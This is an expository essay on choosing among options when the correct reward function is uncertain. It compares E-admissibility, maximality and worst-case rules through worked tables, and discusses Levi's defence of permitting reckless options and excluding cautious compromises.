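# Why E-admissibility permits reckless options, and where caution has to come from

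## Choosing when the right reward function is unknown

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose among the options open to it. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent starts with a probability for each way the world might turn out and with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. To value an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

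EU(x) = p(s1)·u(x, s1) + p(s2)·u(x, s2) + …

Here x is the option, s1, s2 and so on are the possible states of the world, and u(x, s1) is the utility of x's outcome in state s1. An even chance of 20 or 0 has an expected utility of 10, so an agent that follows the rule prefers it to a sure 9.

A reward function compresses this into one step by giving each option a number, with any uncertainty about outcomes already averaged in. Philosophers and economists usually call this a "utility function". Given one reward function and a menu, meaning the set of options available in one decision, the agent takes the option with the highest number, which settles the choice unless there is a tie.

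An agent may be unable to settle on one reward function because it only partly knows the wishes of the person it acts for, or because its own values conflict. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that agents often have to choose before they have balanced their values against one another, and that a rational act then need only be "admissible", which is weaker than optimal. Economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok gave a formal counterpart in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*. They kept the other standard axioms of expected utility but dropped the requirement that an agent can compare every pair of lotteries. They proved that a set of utility functions can represent the remaining preferences, where the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set agrees. So the usual theory yields a set of reward functions once it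 allows for gaps in an agent's preferences.

An agent's candidate set is the set of reward functions it has not ruled out. If every candidate ranks one option above another, the agent can drop the lower one. Decision theorists agree on this principle, called dominance, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on decisions that the available data cannot settle. The paper describes choosing among the remaining options as the "fundamentally hard part".

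### Reward functions as states of the world

Most of the theory of that choice deals with unknown probabilities. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of choosing among six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected payoff if the chance of heads is below 2/5, the third bet does if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and the bet on heads does if it is above 2/3. If an agent picks a probability from the range arbitrarily, its choice of bet will depend on that pick.

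Each of these bets is a pair of numbers, one for heads and one for tails. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, treat all options this way, as lists of numbers with one entry for each state of the world. If candidate reward functions replace the states, an option becomes a list of its values under each candidate, and the candidates have weights in place of probabilities. The calculations don't change, so a theorem about lists of numbers and sets of weights holds in both settings.

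Troffaes measures every payoff on a single utility scale that stays fixed from state to state, so 3 on heads and 3 on tails are equally good. Two separate reward functions are not guaranteed to share a scale. A rule that compares a payoff under one reward function with a payoff under another therefore needs further justification, while a rule that only compares options under the same reward function does not.

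Levi's framework covers doubt about probabilities and values together. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, gives the agent a set of permissible probabilities and a set of permissible utility functions, and pairs every member of the first set with every member of the second. He calls this the cross product rule. Two probabilities and three utility functions make six pairs, so each option has six expected utilities. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one pair.

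The cross product rule, which pairs every admitted probability function with every admitted utility function, is open to challenge. Suppose two advisers differ in both their probabilities and their values. The rule admits each adviser's own view, but it also admits the first adviser's probabilities combined with the second's values, which neither of them holds. Levi reports a result by Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showing that the rule cannot hold if the agent's firm preferences are exactly those that two such advisers share. He calls the objection serious but thinks he can answer it. *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2009) avoids the issue by defining the rule for any set of probability-utility pairs, with the full cross product as a special case. The problem does not arise if the probabilities are known and only the reward function is in doubt, and each candidate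 reward function then gives one expected value per option.

### Four options and two definitions

Take an agent with three candidates, R1, R2 and R3, and a menu of four options.

| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | −100 | −100 | 50 |
| P | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Q | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Steady | 7 | 7 | 7 |

No option here dominates another, so dominance rules out none of the four. Two other, competing rules have been proposed for deciding which of them the agent may choose.

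Levi (1974), in *On indeterminate probabilities*, introduced the first, E-admissibility, for agents with a set of probabilities. Carried over to reward functions, it permits an option if that option is best on the menu under at least one candidate. Write C for the candidate set and M for the menu. Then x is E-admissible when

∃R ∈ C such that ∀y ∈ M: R(x) ≥ R(y).

In words, there is some reward function in C under which x does at least as well as everything else on the menu.

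The second rule is maximality. Levi traces the word to Amartya Sen's work on social choice, and the statistician Peter Walley made the rule central to his theory of imprecise probabilities. An option is maximal if no single other option beats it under every candidate. In symbols, x is maximal when

∀y ∈ M, ∃R ∈ C such that R(x) ≥ R(y).

The two formulas differ only in the order of "for all" and "there is". An E-admissible option must be at least as good as all its rivals under a single reward function, whereas for a maximal option the reward function can differ from rival to rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but a maximal option may not be E-admissible.

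In the table, P has the highest entry under R1, Q under R2 and Bold under R3, so these three are E-admissible. Steady is not best under any reward function, but it is still maximal because it beats Bold under R1, P under R2 by 7 to 4, and Q under R1 by the same margin. The other three are maximal because each is best under one reward function. Maximality therefore permits all four options, while E-admissibility excludes only Steady.

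Because both formulas use "at least as good", an option that ties for first place under one candidate passes both tests, even if the option it ties with does better under all the others. Troffaes, in his paper on the coin, removes such options before applying either rule. The table has no tie for first place in any column, so this step changes nothing here.

If the candidate set contains only one reward function, both rules pick the option that scores highest under it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues make the corresponding point about probabilities in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, where each rule agrees with maximising expected utility when the set contains only one probability. Both rules therefore extend the ordinary theory, and they differ only when the candidates disagree.

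They are also set-valued, which means that they return all the permitted options, and there may be more than one. Decadt and colleagues explain that the agent has rejected the options outside the set, and that the model holds too little information to choose among those inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports Jon Williamson's objection that incomparable options leave the agent paralysed, and replies that one reason for using a set was to represent options the agent cannot compare. That is a fair defence of the representation, but an agent facing the table still has to act, and the reply does not tell it what to do.

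### A list of candidates or all their weightings

So far the candidate set has been a bare list of three reward functions. Levi's version is larger. A weighting assigns each candidate a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one, and so produces a mixed reward function:

Rw(x) = w1·R1(x) + w2·R2(x) + w3·R3(x).

With a weight of one third on each candidate, P and Q both score 8, Steady scores 7 and Bold scores −50. Levi held that an agent undecided between two probability functions should also treat every weighted average of them as permissible, and he took the same view of utility functions. An option is then E-admissible if it is best under at least one weighting. This larger set still includes the original candidates, since putting all the weight on R1 gives back R1.

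Adding weighted averages of the reward functions to the set can change which options are E-admissible. A small case in Levi's 1999 paper shows this if its two columns are read as two reward functions. One gamble has the row (45, −55), a second has (−55, 45), and refusing both has (0, 0). When the set contains only the two reward functions, refusing is never best, because the first gamble wins in the first column and the second gamble in the second. At equal weights, though, each gamble is worth −5 and refusing is worth 0. Refusing is best for any weight on the first column between 0.45 and 0.55, so it becomes E-admissible once the set includes the weighted averages.

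Maximality permits the same options whether we use only the listed candidates or add their weighted averages. If y scores higher than x under every candidate, it also scores higher under every weighted average of them, so adding the averages never changes whether x is ruled out. In the table of four options, adding them doesn't change which options are E-admissible either. P, Q and Bold already qualify, and Steady still doesn't because, under any weighting, P or Q scores higher.

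Levi admitted weighted averages of rival views because he thought an agent in suspense between those views should not rule out ways of resolving the conflict, and averages "have all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, which quotes this passage, finds the case underdeveloped. For utility functions, Levi appeals to a theorem by John Harsanyi and another by Blackwell and Girshick, both of which support linear averaging, but he says little in defence of their premises. The appendix finds his argument for probabilities even less clear, and raises the puzzle that two events can be independent under each of two probability functions but not under an average of the two. Decadt and colleagues drop the requirement to include averages, and count it a strength of their method that what an agent reveals by rejecting options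 can lead to a set with gaps.

Which version suits reward functions probably depends on why the agent has several. If the agent is torn between values, it might come to accept a mixture as a compromise, and Levi's reasoning is somewhat persuasive. If exactly one candidate is right and the agent does not know which, a mixture is not another hypothesis about what is right. The weights would then have to express the agent's confidence in each candidate, and an agent with no view on that might reasonably consider only the original candidates.

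### What counts as reckless

Under R1, Bold falls 112 short of P, the best option, while P and Q are only 8 apart. Under R2 the figures are the same with P and Q exchanged. Here, an option is reckless if it is best under one candidate and far worse than the alternatives under the others. "Far" is relative to the other gaps in the same column. Bold's shortfall under R1 is fourteen times the gap between P and Q, and doubling every number in the column or adding 1,000 to each would not change that ratio.

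Bold is E-admissible only because of R3. The best option is P or Q depending on whether R1 or R2 is used, but Steady ranks second and Bold last under both. Under R3, Bold ranks first and Steady last. A candidate reward function is extreme if its ranking of the options differs sharply from the other candidates' rankings, as R3's does. This difference doesn't show whether R3 is mistaken. If R3 is right, Bold is the best option, and an agent that avoids it gives up at least 42 in reward.

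A cautious agent avoids reckless options when the menu includes an option that is tolerable under every candidate reward function. In the table, P, Q and Steady are all tolerable in this way, with lowest entries of 4, 4 and 7. An agent that ranked options by their lowest entry would choose Steady, but an agent that is cautious in the sense used here could also choose P or Q.

Keeping several reward functions acknowledges that any one of them could be wrong, but it does not necessarily make an agent more careful. An agent certain of R1 would choose P, and an agent certain of R2 would choose Q. Neither would consider Bold. An agent that keeps R1 and R2 and adds R3, out of what looks like modesty, may choose Bold without breaking either rule.

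## How a single reward function keeps an option permitted

An agent can collect the E-admissible options one candidate at a time. Write best(R, M) for the options on menu M that score highest under R. With three candidates, the permitted set is

E(C, M) = best(R1, M) ∪ best(R2, M) ∪ best(R3, M),

where ∪ merges the sets. In the table of four options these sets are {P}, {Q} and {Bold}. Decadt and colleagues and Troffaes both write the rule as a union like this one, with probability functions where the reward functions stand here.

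The philosopher Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, describes an agent's probability functions as a "credal committee" that makes the agent's choices. No single member can veto an option under either E-admissibility or maximality. E-admissibility permits any option that at least one member ranks best, and maximality rules out an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it.

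### Why the other candidates cannot remove an option

Suppose the agent adds 97 more reward functions to the set, each ranking the four options as R1 or R2 does. Bold now comes first under one reward function and last under 99. It is still E-admissible, because the union still includes best(R3, M). Bold would be excluded only if it came first under none of the reward functions in the set.

The size of Bold's losses makes no difference either. If both of its −100s were −1,000,000, Bold would still be permitted, because only the comparison under R3 matters, and there Bold scores 50 while its rivals score 8, 8 and 7. Even with losses of −1,000,000 under R1 and R2, a score of 8.01 under R3 would be enough.

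Bold's losses don't count against it, because the rule compares options only under the same reward function. Weighing its loss of 112 under R1 against its gain of 42 under R3 would require comparing points across reward functions, which the rule never does when it has only a list of candidate reward functions.

### Adding candidates never removes an option

Let the agent enlarge its candidate set from C to D, keeping everything in C, while the menu stays the same. If x is E-admissible under C, some reward function R in C scores x at least as high as everything else on the menu. R is also in D, so x is E-admissible under D as well. In symbols,

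if C ⊆ D, then E(C, M) ⊆ E(D, M).

An agent that considers only R1 may choose only P. Adding R2 also permits Q, and adding R3 also permits Bold. Neither addition rules out any option. As long as the menu stays fixed, the agent can rule out Bold only by dropping a reward function.

Troffaes states the general result that the smaller the set of probabilities, the smaller the set of optimal decisions. Nearly the same proof works for maximality. If x is maximal under C, then for each option y, x does at least as well as y under some reward function R in C. R is also in the larger set D, so x is maximal under D too.

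His menu of six bets on a coin shows how this can go wrong. Only one of the bets can lose money. It pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The plain bet on heads, which pays 4 or nothing, has a higher expected payoff until the chance of heads reaches 75%, so both rules exclude the risky bet when the agent's range for that chance is 28–70%. Above 75%, the risky bet has the higher expected payoff. An agent that became less sure about the coin and widened its range to 28–80% would therefore gain permission to take the one bet that can lose money.

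The word "conservative" can obscure this, because in this literature it means rejecting as few options as possible. Decadt and colleagues write that larger sets of probabilities "lead to more conservative choice functions", and they describe a careful decision-maker as one who rejects an option only when the available information implies the rejection. An agent that adds R3 to its set becomes more conservative in this sense, and may therefore choose Bold.

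In the extreme case, adding one candidate reward function can make every option E-admissible. If the function gives all four options the same number, they all tie for first place, so all four are E-admissible, including Steady. The agent might include such a function because it thinks it possible that nothing of value depends on this choice. Removing dominated options first would not rule any out, because the table has none.

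Greater doubt about the reward function can only add to the options E-admissibility permits, but it can remove options under the worst-case rule, which picks the option whose lowest value across the set is highest. Under that rule, an agent that considers only R1 picks P. When it adds R2, P's lowest value falls to 4 while Steady's stays at 7, so the agent switches to Steady. Troffaes notes that the probabilistic version of this rule, Γ-maximin, lacks the monotonicity property and usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance.

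### The most reckless maximiser sets the limit

The union also fixes how badly an agent can act while obeying the rule. For each candidate, imagine an agent that is certain of that reward function and simply maximises it. Together, the options these single-minded agents might choose are exactly the options that E-admissibility permits. Now pick any standard for judging how bad an option is, and write h(x) for the badness of x by that standard. Then

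max of h(x) over E(C, M) = max over R in C of [max of h(x) over best(R, M)].

The rule permits the same options that the single-minded agents might choose, so the worst option it permits is as bad as the worst option any of them might choose.

Suppose R1 is right. The agent certain of R1 gets 12, the agent certain of R2 gets 4, and the agent certain of R3 gets −100. An agent that keeps all three reward functions and obeys E-admissibility might also get −100. It could do better by choosing P, but the rule doesn't favour P. Being uncertain therefore guarantees the agent no better result than being certain of R3.

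The equality does limit how badly an agent can do. E-admissibility would never permit an option worth −100 under all three reward functions on this menu, since no single-minded agent would take it. Maximality has no such limit. If the menu also included an option worth −200 under R1, 5 under R2 and 9 under R3, maximality would permit it. The option beats P and Bold under R2, and Q and Steady under R3, so no single rival beats it under every reward function. E-admissibility would rule it out, because it is not best under any of the candidates or any weighting of them. If R1 is right, an agent using maximality could therefore do twice as badly as the agent certain of R3. This is an advantage of E-admissibility, although the worst candidate in the set determines how much protection the limit gives.

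Troffaes also proves that the option with the highest best case is always E-admissible, however many candidate reward functions the agent considers. In the table, this option is Bold, whose 50 is the largest entry. To see why, let x be the option with the highest best case, and let R be the reward function under which x reaches it. Under R, no rival can score more than its own best case, which is no higher than x's. So x is best under R and therefore E-admissible.

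The option with the highest worst case has no matching guarantee. Troffaes proves only that it is maximal. In the table, that option is Steady, the only one that E-admissibility excludes.

### How much weight Bold needs

If the agent follows Levi and adds all the weighted averages to its set, Bold's losses do enter the calculation. Because the weights sum to one, the values simplify to

Bold = −100 + 150·w3
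P = 8 + 4·(w1 − w2)
Q = 8 − 4·(w1 − w2).

The better of P and Q is worth 8 plus four times the difference between w1 and w2, whichever of the two is larger. It is never below 8, so Steady, at 7, can be left aside. Bold is best when

−100 + 150·w3 ≥ 8 + 4·|w1 − w2|.

If the remaining weight is split equally between R1 and R2, this requires w3 to be at least 108/150, or 0.72. If all the remaining weight is on one of them, the threshold rises to 8/11, or about 0.727. Bold is therefore never best when R3 has a weight below 0.72 and always best when it has more than about 0.727. Between those values, whether Bold is best depends on how the remaining weight is split between R1 and R2.

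Any cap on R3's weight below 0.72 rules out Bold. With a cap of 0.7, Bold is worth at most 5, so Steady beats it under every remaining weighting, and dominance alone is enough to reject it. The agent would need a reason for the cap, which E-admissibility does not supply.

Without a cap, larger losses make Bold harder to support but never exclude it. Suppose Bold is worth −L under both R1 and R2. With those two equally weighted, Bold is best once R3's weight reaches

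(L + 8) / (L + 50).

The threshold is 0.72 for a loss of 100, 0.96 for a loss of 1,000, and about 0.99996 for a loss of a million. It never reaches 1, so a set that allows R3 to have all the weight permits Bold whatever the loss. The loss affects only how many weightings support Bold, and statisticians at LMU Munich, including Augustin, have proposed ways to measure this.

These thresholds also hold only if the three reward functions share a scale. Doubling every number in R3's column lowers the first threshold from 0.72 to about 0.56.

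Deleting R3 while keeping the mixtures doesn't rule out Bold. Deletion works only when the set is a bare list, where Bold has no other support. In a set that contains weighted averages, R3 is an extreme point, a member that is not an average of other members, and an option that is strictly best at an extreme point is also best at nearby weightings. Bold leads by 42 when R3 has all the weight. Moving a share m of the weight to the other two candidates lowers Bold's value by 150m and raises the better of P and Q by at most 4m. Bold therefore still leads whenever m is below 42/154, or about 0.27, which gives the same 0.727 threshold for R3's weight.

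The same reasoning applies to any finite menu, because a small change in the weights can only change each option's value slightly. Troffaes gives a bound on this change in his work on approximating sets of probabilities. If the absolute differences between two weightings add up to δ, an option's value changes by at most δ times the difference between its highest and lowest entries. For the table, this guarantees that Bold stays best until R3's weight falls to about 0.87, though the direct calculation shows that it stays best well below that.

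The option must be strictly ahead at the extreme point, because one that only ties for first place there can fall behind as soon as the weights move.

### A bet that is almost dominated

In Bradley's example, a tiny bonus turns such a tie into a strict lead. An agent knows nothing about the bias of a coin, so its set contains every chance of heads from 0 to 1. It can choose between two bets. The first pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The second pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads.

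If the chance of heads is p, the first bet has an expected payoff of p pounds and the ten-heads bet has an expected payoff of p¹⁰ pounds. The two are equal when p is 0 or 1, and the first is higher for every value in between. The ten-heads bet ties for best at those two values, so it passes the basic test for E-admissibility. Bradley, like Troffaes, therefore removes dominated bets before applying the rule.

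The sweetened ten-heads bet adds a small bonus that the agent receives however the coin lands. Bradley doesn't specify its size. If it is a penny, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Chance of heads | One head | Ten heads in a row, plus 1p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0p | 1p |
| 0.1 | 10p | 1.0p |
| 0.5 | 50p | 1.1p |
| 0.77 | 77p | 8.3p |
| 0.9 | 90p | 35.9p |
| 0.99 | 99p | 91.4p |
| 1 | 100p | 101p |

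The sweetened bet is better than the one-head bet only if the chance of heads is below about 1% or above about 99.9%, and then by at most a penny. Between those values it is worse by up to 69p. But the one-head bet no longer dominates it, so it is maximal. It is also E-admissible, because it is strictly best at both ends of the range. Bradley calls it "almost dominated" and thinks it unfortunate that maximality does not rule it out. E-admissibility is often stricter, but Bradley finds that it does not rule out the bet either.

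Bradley's doctoral thesis, *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, adds an objection about continuity. As the bonus shrinks from a penny toward zero, the ten-heads bet gets less and less reasonable, yet both rules permit it for any bonus above zero. At zero, they exclude it once dominated bets are removed. An agent could avoid this jump by rejecting only bets that do strictly worse under every probability, but that would be worse, because the agent could then take the ten-heads bet with no bonus at all.

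Permitting the sweetened bet is in one way harder to excuse than permitting Bold, because Bold offers a large gain if R3 is right, while the sweetened bet can never gain more than a penny over its rival. But Bold is dangerous under two of the three reward functions, whereas the sweetened bet is a poor bargain at most biases but cannot lose money. Its guaranteed bonus also gives it a higher worst case than its rival, and Bradley notes that an agent ranking the bets by their lowest expected payoff would pick it.

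A defender of the rules could say that the problem is the set. Few people who pick up a coin seriously consider that it might never land heads. If the agent considers only chances of heads between 2% and 99%, the one-head bet is better at every chance in that range, and both rules exclude the sweetened one. This reply is fair, and it applies to R3 too. But it means the agent has to be careful about what it includes in the set, because neither rule will correct for an extreme member afterwards.

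### Levi's reason for permitting such options

Levi accepts and defends the rule's permissiveness. If an option is best on an evaluation that the agent has considered and found no grounds to reject, then in Levi's words it is one the agent "has failed to eliminate from consideration". Choosing that option doesn't commit the agent to thinking that it is best under every evaluation still in play, or that the evaluation favouring it is the only correct one. On this view, an agent can choose Bold without believing in R3, as long as R3 is still in the set.

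Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, applies this to sets of utility functions. When the circumstances are known, an option is prohibited if no permissible utility function ranks it first, and permissible otherwise. In Levi's main example, two leaders, George and Tony, must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first and pulling out last, Tony ranks them the other way round, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. They value the possible consequences alike but disagree about how likely those consequences are.

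Levi thinks that if the two leaders want to deliberate without begging the question, each should retreat to a shared position in which both of their probability functions are permissible. Staying and pulling out are then both permitted, although each is one leader's last choice. The strength of Tony's objection to staying does not count against it, just as Bold's score under R1 does not count against Bold.

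Levi argues that giving each view a weight, so that the objections count, would end the suspension of judgement. He develops this argument from one he finds in the statistician L. J. Savage. If George and Tony assigned a probability to each of their two probability functions, they could average the two and would be committed to the result, which is a single view. Similarly, in the table, an agent that evaluates its options by the equal mixture alone rejects Bold only because it has replaced its three reward functions with one.

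The argument rests on Levi's view that probability and value judgements are neither true nor false, so the agent has no fact to be more or less confident about. That view fits an agent torn between values better than one trying to work out what a particular person wants. The second agent can reasonably think R1 is more likely than R3 to describe that person's wishes, but E-admissibility doesn't use that information when applied to a list of reward functions without probabilities.

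Levi also draws an analogy with belief. An agent should never judge a proposition true if it has ruled the proposition out, and likewise it should never judge an option admissible if no permissible evaluation makes it best. The analogy supports excluding those options. It gives much less support to permitting every option that some permissible evaluation makes best, because an agent may not assert a proposition just because it might be true. To justify permitting these options, Levi has to rely on the idea that the agent has failed to eliminate them, and he claims only that they are admissible "as far as considerations of expected utility are concerned". He leaves room for a secondary criterion, so permitting an option in his sense may fall well short of recommending it.

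In his 2006 paper, he also asks agents to keep an open mind, and one reason he gives for including weighted averages is that an agent who includes them rules out fewer evaluations. He also rejects maximality there, as an example of how weakening the standards of rational choice can go too far. The two positions are consistent but in tension, because by the monotonicity result, every evaluation that an open-minded agent keeps either leaves its permitted options unchanged or adds to them.

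## Why the rule can forbid the cautious compromise

Even when the candidate set includes every weighted average, E-admissibility permits Bold, which could lose the agent 100, and forbids Steady, which has the best worst case. Levi knew that his rule could exclude a safe option, and he defended this with an example of his own.

### A refusal that is never best

In his 1999 paper, Levi describes an agent that can take one of two gambles or refuse both. Exactly one of two hypotheses, H1 and H2, is true.

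| Option | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 55 | −45 |
| G2 | −45 | 55 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are in dollars, and Levi assumes that utility is linear in money, so the same numbers serve as utilities. The agent rules out no probability for H1, so its set contains every value x from 0 to 1. The expected values are

G1 = 100x − 45
G2 = 55 − 100x
Refuse = 0.

G1 beats refusing when x is above 0.45, and G2 beats refusing when x is below 0.55, so at least one gamble beats refusing at every x. The expected values of the two gambles always add up to 10, so the better gamble always has an expected value of at least 5. E-admissibility therefore forbids refusing, even though either gamble can lose 45 and refusing loses nothing.

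Neither gamble beats refusing under every probability, though. If the menu held only G1 and the refusal, both would be E-admissible, and the same goes for G2 and the refusal. Refusing beats G1 only when x is below 0.45 and beats G2 only when x is above 0.55. No single probability makes it better than both, so refusing becomes inadmissible only when both gambles are on the menu. Levi accepts that this violates what the economist Amartya Sen called property γ, under which an option that is permitted on each of several menus stays permitted when they are merged.

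Steady fits the same pattern. It beats P under R2 and Q under R1, but no reward function or weighting ranks it above both. Removing either P or Q would make Steady E-admissible, but removing Bold would not.

In Levi's second version, the case that showed the effect of adding weighted averages, each gamble wins 45 or loses 55. Refusing is then best near even odds, and E-admissibility permits all three options. If each gamble won or lost 50, refusing would tie for best at even odds, so it would still be permitted. The rule therefore forbids refusing only when a gamble's win is larger than its loss.

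Levi explained what he thought was wrong with refusing in an earlier paper, *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice* (1982). He was answering Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who held that an agent should choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In his example, Miss Julie can bet on a tennis match between two players whose abilities she knows nothing about. One gamble pays 55 if player 1 wins and loses 45 otherwise. Another loses 46 if player 1 wins and pays 54 otherwise. She can also refuse both. Gärdenfors and Sahlin had called the safe choice in a similar case "intuitively the best option". Levi replied that if Miss Julie knew player 1's chance of winning, she would take one of the gambles, whatever that chance was. The better gamble is worth at least 4.5 at every chance. Levi concluded that refusing is inadmissible, but he did not claim that it is worse than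 either gamble. He held that the three options are incomparable in expected utility.

This reply depends on what the agent could learn. In the version with wins of 45 and losses of 55, an agent that learned which hypothesis is true would also never refuse, yet Levi permits refusing there because it is best if the objective probability of H1 is one half. An agent unsure about reward functions may have no such probability to discover. If exactly one candidate is right, the agent can only learn which one, and it would then never choose a compromise that comes second under every candidate. For that agent, Levi's argument would forbid nearly every hedge, including ones that his own rule permits once the set includes the weighted averages.

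### The upper edge of the value lines

Schervish and colleagues give a similar example with a narrower set of probabilities, and a graph of it shows why the rule forbids the compromise. Option f pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, option g pays the reverse, and option h pays 0.4 in both. The agent's probability for the first state lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

On a graph with that probability on the horizontal axis and expected value on the vertical axis, the line for f rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the line for g falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and they cross at 0.5. The line for h is flat at 0.4. The upper edge of the three lines is a V, which follows g down to the crossing and then f up. An option is E-admissible if its line touches this edge somewhere. The lines for f and g do, but the line for h passes 0.1 below the bottom of the V.

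Maximality compares the lines two at a time. The line for h is above the line for f on the left of the graph and above the line for g on the right, so neither line is above h's everywhere, and maximality permits all three options. The worst-case rule compares only the lowest point of each line, which is 0.25 for f, 0.25 for g and 0.4 for h.

| Rule | f and g | h |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | permits | forbids |
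| Maximality | permits | permits |
| Worst-case rule | forbids | permits |

E-admissibility and the worst-case rule therefore give opposite answers about every option on this menu. How far they disagree depends on h's sure payment. If h paid less than 0.25, both f and g would beat it at every probability, and all three rules would reject it. Between 0.25 and 0.5, E-admissibility forbids h, while the worst-case rule picks only h. From 0.5 to 0.75, E-admissibility permits h alongside f and g. Above 0.75, all three rules select only h.

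The upper edge of a set of straight lines can sag between its ends but never bulge upward. An option that does equally well everywhere has a flat line, which touches the edge only if it is at least as high as the edge's lowest point. With three reward functions, the horizontal axis becomes a triangle of weightings and the lines become flat surfaces, but the same reasoning applies. Steady would have to be worth at least 8 to touch the upper surface, because the better of P and Q is worth at least 8 under every weighting.

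### Tossing a coin instead

The best defence of excluding the compromise, h, is that the agent can improve on it by tossing a coin, without learning anything. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, point out that a fair toss between f and g has an expected value of 0.5 at every probability, against 0.4 for h. Any coin that selects f with a chance between 0.4 and 0.6 also has a higher expected value than h at every probability.

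A fair toss between P and Q is worth 8 under R1 (half of 12 plus half of 4), and also under R2 and R3, so it beats Steady by one point under every candidate. Any coin that selects P with a chance between 3/8 and 5/8 also beats Steady under all three. In Levi's first version, a fair toss between the gambles is worth 5 under either hypothesis, which beats refusing. In his second version it is worth −5, and no other coin gives a positive value under both hypotheses. Refusing is therefore E-admissible only in the second version, where no coin beats it.

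A theorem guarantees this match. Seidenfeld and colleagues trace it to Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, a paper on what rational players might do in a game. In a two-player game with finitely many strategies, a strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the opponent is worse than some randomised strategy, whatever the opponent does. Reward functions can take the place of the opponent's strategies. Let the candidate set C and the menu M both be finite, and let q be a lottery that selects each option y with chance q(y). Its value under R is

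R(q) = sum over y in M of q(y)·R(y).

The theorem then reads:

if x is not best on M under any weighting of C, then there is a lottery q over M such that R(q) > R(x) for every R ∈ C.

Conversely, if a lottery beats x under every candidate, it also beats x under every weighting. Under any one weighting, the lottery's value is an average of the values of the options in it, so at least one of those options is worth at least as much as the lottery. That option is therefore worth more than x, so x is not best under any weighting.

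The theorem is harder to prove, because the best rival may change with the weighting while the lottery has to stay the same. Pearce used John von Neumann's minimax theorem. The proof considers a game in which one player chooses a lottery over the menu, an opponent chooses the weights, and the first player receives the lottery's value minus the value of x. Because x is never best, the first player could always secure a positive amount after seeing the weights. The minimax theorem implies that the first player can guarantee just as much by choosing a lottery before seeing them. For Steady the amount is 1, because the better of P and Q leads by only 1 at equal weights, and the fair toss leads by 1 under every candidate.

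Schervish and colleagues extend the result to agents that have ruled out some probabilities. The lottery then has to beat x only under the probabilities that remain, and the agent can build it entirely from E-admissible options. Their proof requires the set of remaining probabilities to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The set must also include either its whole boundary or, if the menu is finite, none of it.

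They show with a three-state example that when a set includes only part of its boundary, a gamble may never be best even though no lottery beats it throughout the set. One gamble pays 0.2 in every state, another pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, and a third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. The third gamble ties with the sure 0.2 along one edge of the set. On the part of the edge that the set includes, the second gamble is better than both, so the third is never best. To beat the third gamble there, a lottery must include some share of the second. Near the excluded part of the edge, however, any such share makes the lottery worse than the third gamble. This problem does not arise for a finite list of reward functions with all its weightings, because that set includes its whole boundary.

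Peter Walley had already proved a closely related result. If the menu contains every lottery over its options, and the set of probabilities is convex and includes its boundary, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options. On such a menu, if an option is not best under any probability in the set, some lottery beats it under all of them, so maximality excludes the option too.

The theorem and its converse give E-admissibility a clear rationale when the set includes all the weightings, because the rule then forbids an option exactly when some lottery over the menu beats it under every candidate. The rule permits Bold because Bold is worth 50 under R3, where no lottery over the other three options is worth more than 8.

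### Whether the coin justifies the exclusion

The agent may have no way to randomise. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that menus contain all lotteries over their options, but Levi regards such menus as "the exception rather than the rule". He argues that if every lottery were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. He had made a similar point in 1982 about the tennis bets, where he saw no reason to suppose that Miss Julie could always choose by tossing a coin.

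Without a coin, the option that was supposed to make Steady pointless is not available. The agent has to choose among P, Q and Bold, all of which have a lower worst case than Steady. To justify rejecting Steady anyway, Seidenfeld and colleagues use an axiom about mixtures, which says that an agent who would reject an option from a menu containing all the lotteries must also reject it from the menu without them. E-admissibility satisfies this axiom, but maximality does not.

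The axiom is reasonable for an agent with a definite weighting. Under any one weighting, P or Q is worth at least as much as the toss, so the agent loses nothing by having no coin. An agent without a definite weighting does not know which of the two to take. The toss would guarantee it an expected 8 under every candidate, while choosing P or Q outright may leave it with 4. This agent is worse off without the coin, and it is hard to see why it should then have to give up Steady as well.

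If the agent can toss a coin, the toss is itself an option, with a row of 8, 8 and 8. It dominates Steady, so the agent can reject Steady without E-admissibility. The coin therefore supports the exclusion only where dominance, a much less controversial principle, already excludes Steady. Levi's own argument does not depend on the coin. He excludes the refusal because no permissible evaluation makes it best, whether or not the agent can randomise. But he then lacks the practical argument that the agent could have done better.

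If the set contains only the three reward functions and not their weighted averages, the rule forbids the toss too, which makes the defence even odder. The toss is worth 8 in each column, while the highest values in the three columns are 12, 12 and 50. If the set includes all the weightings, the rule permits the toss, but only because it ties with P and Q when R1 and R2 have equal weight.

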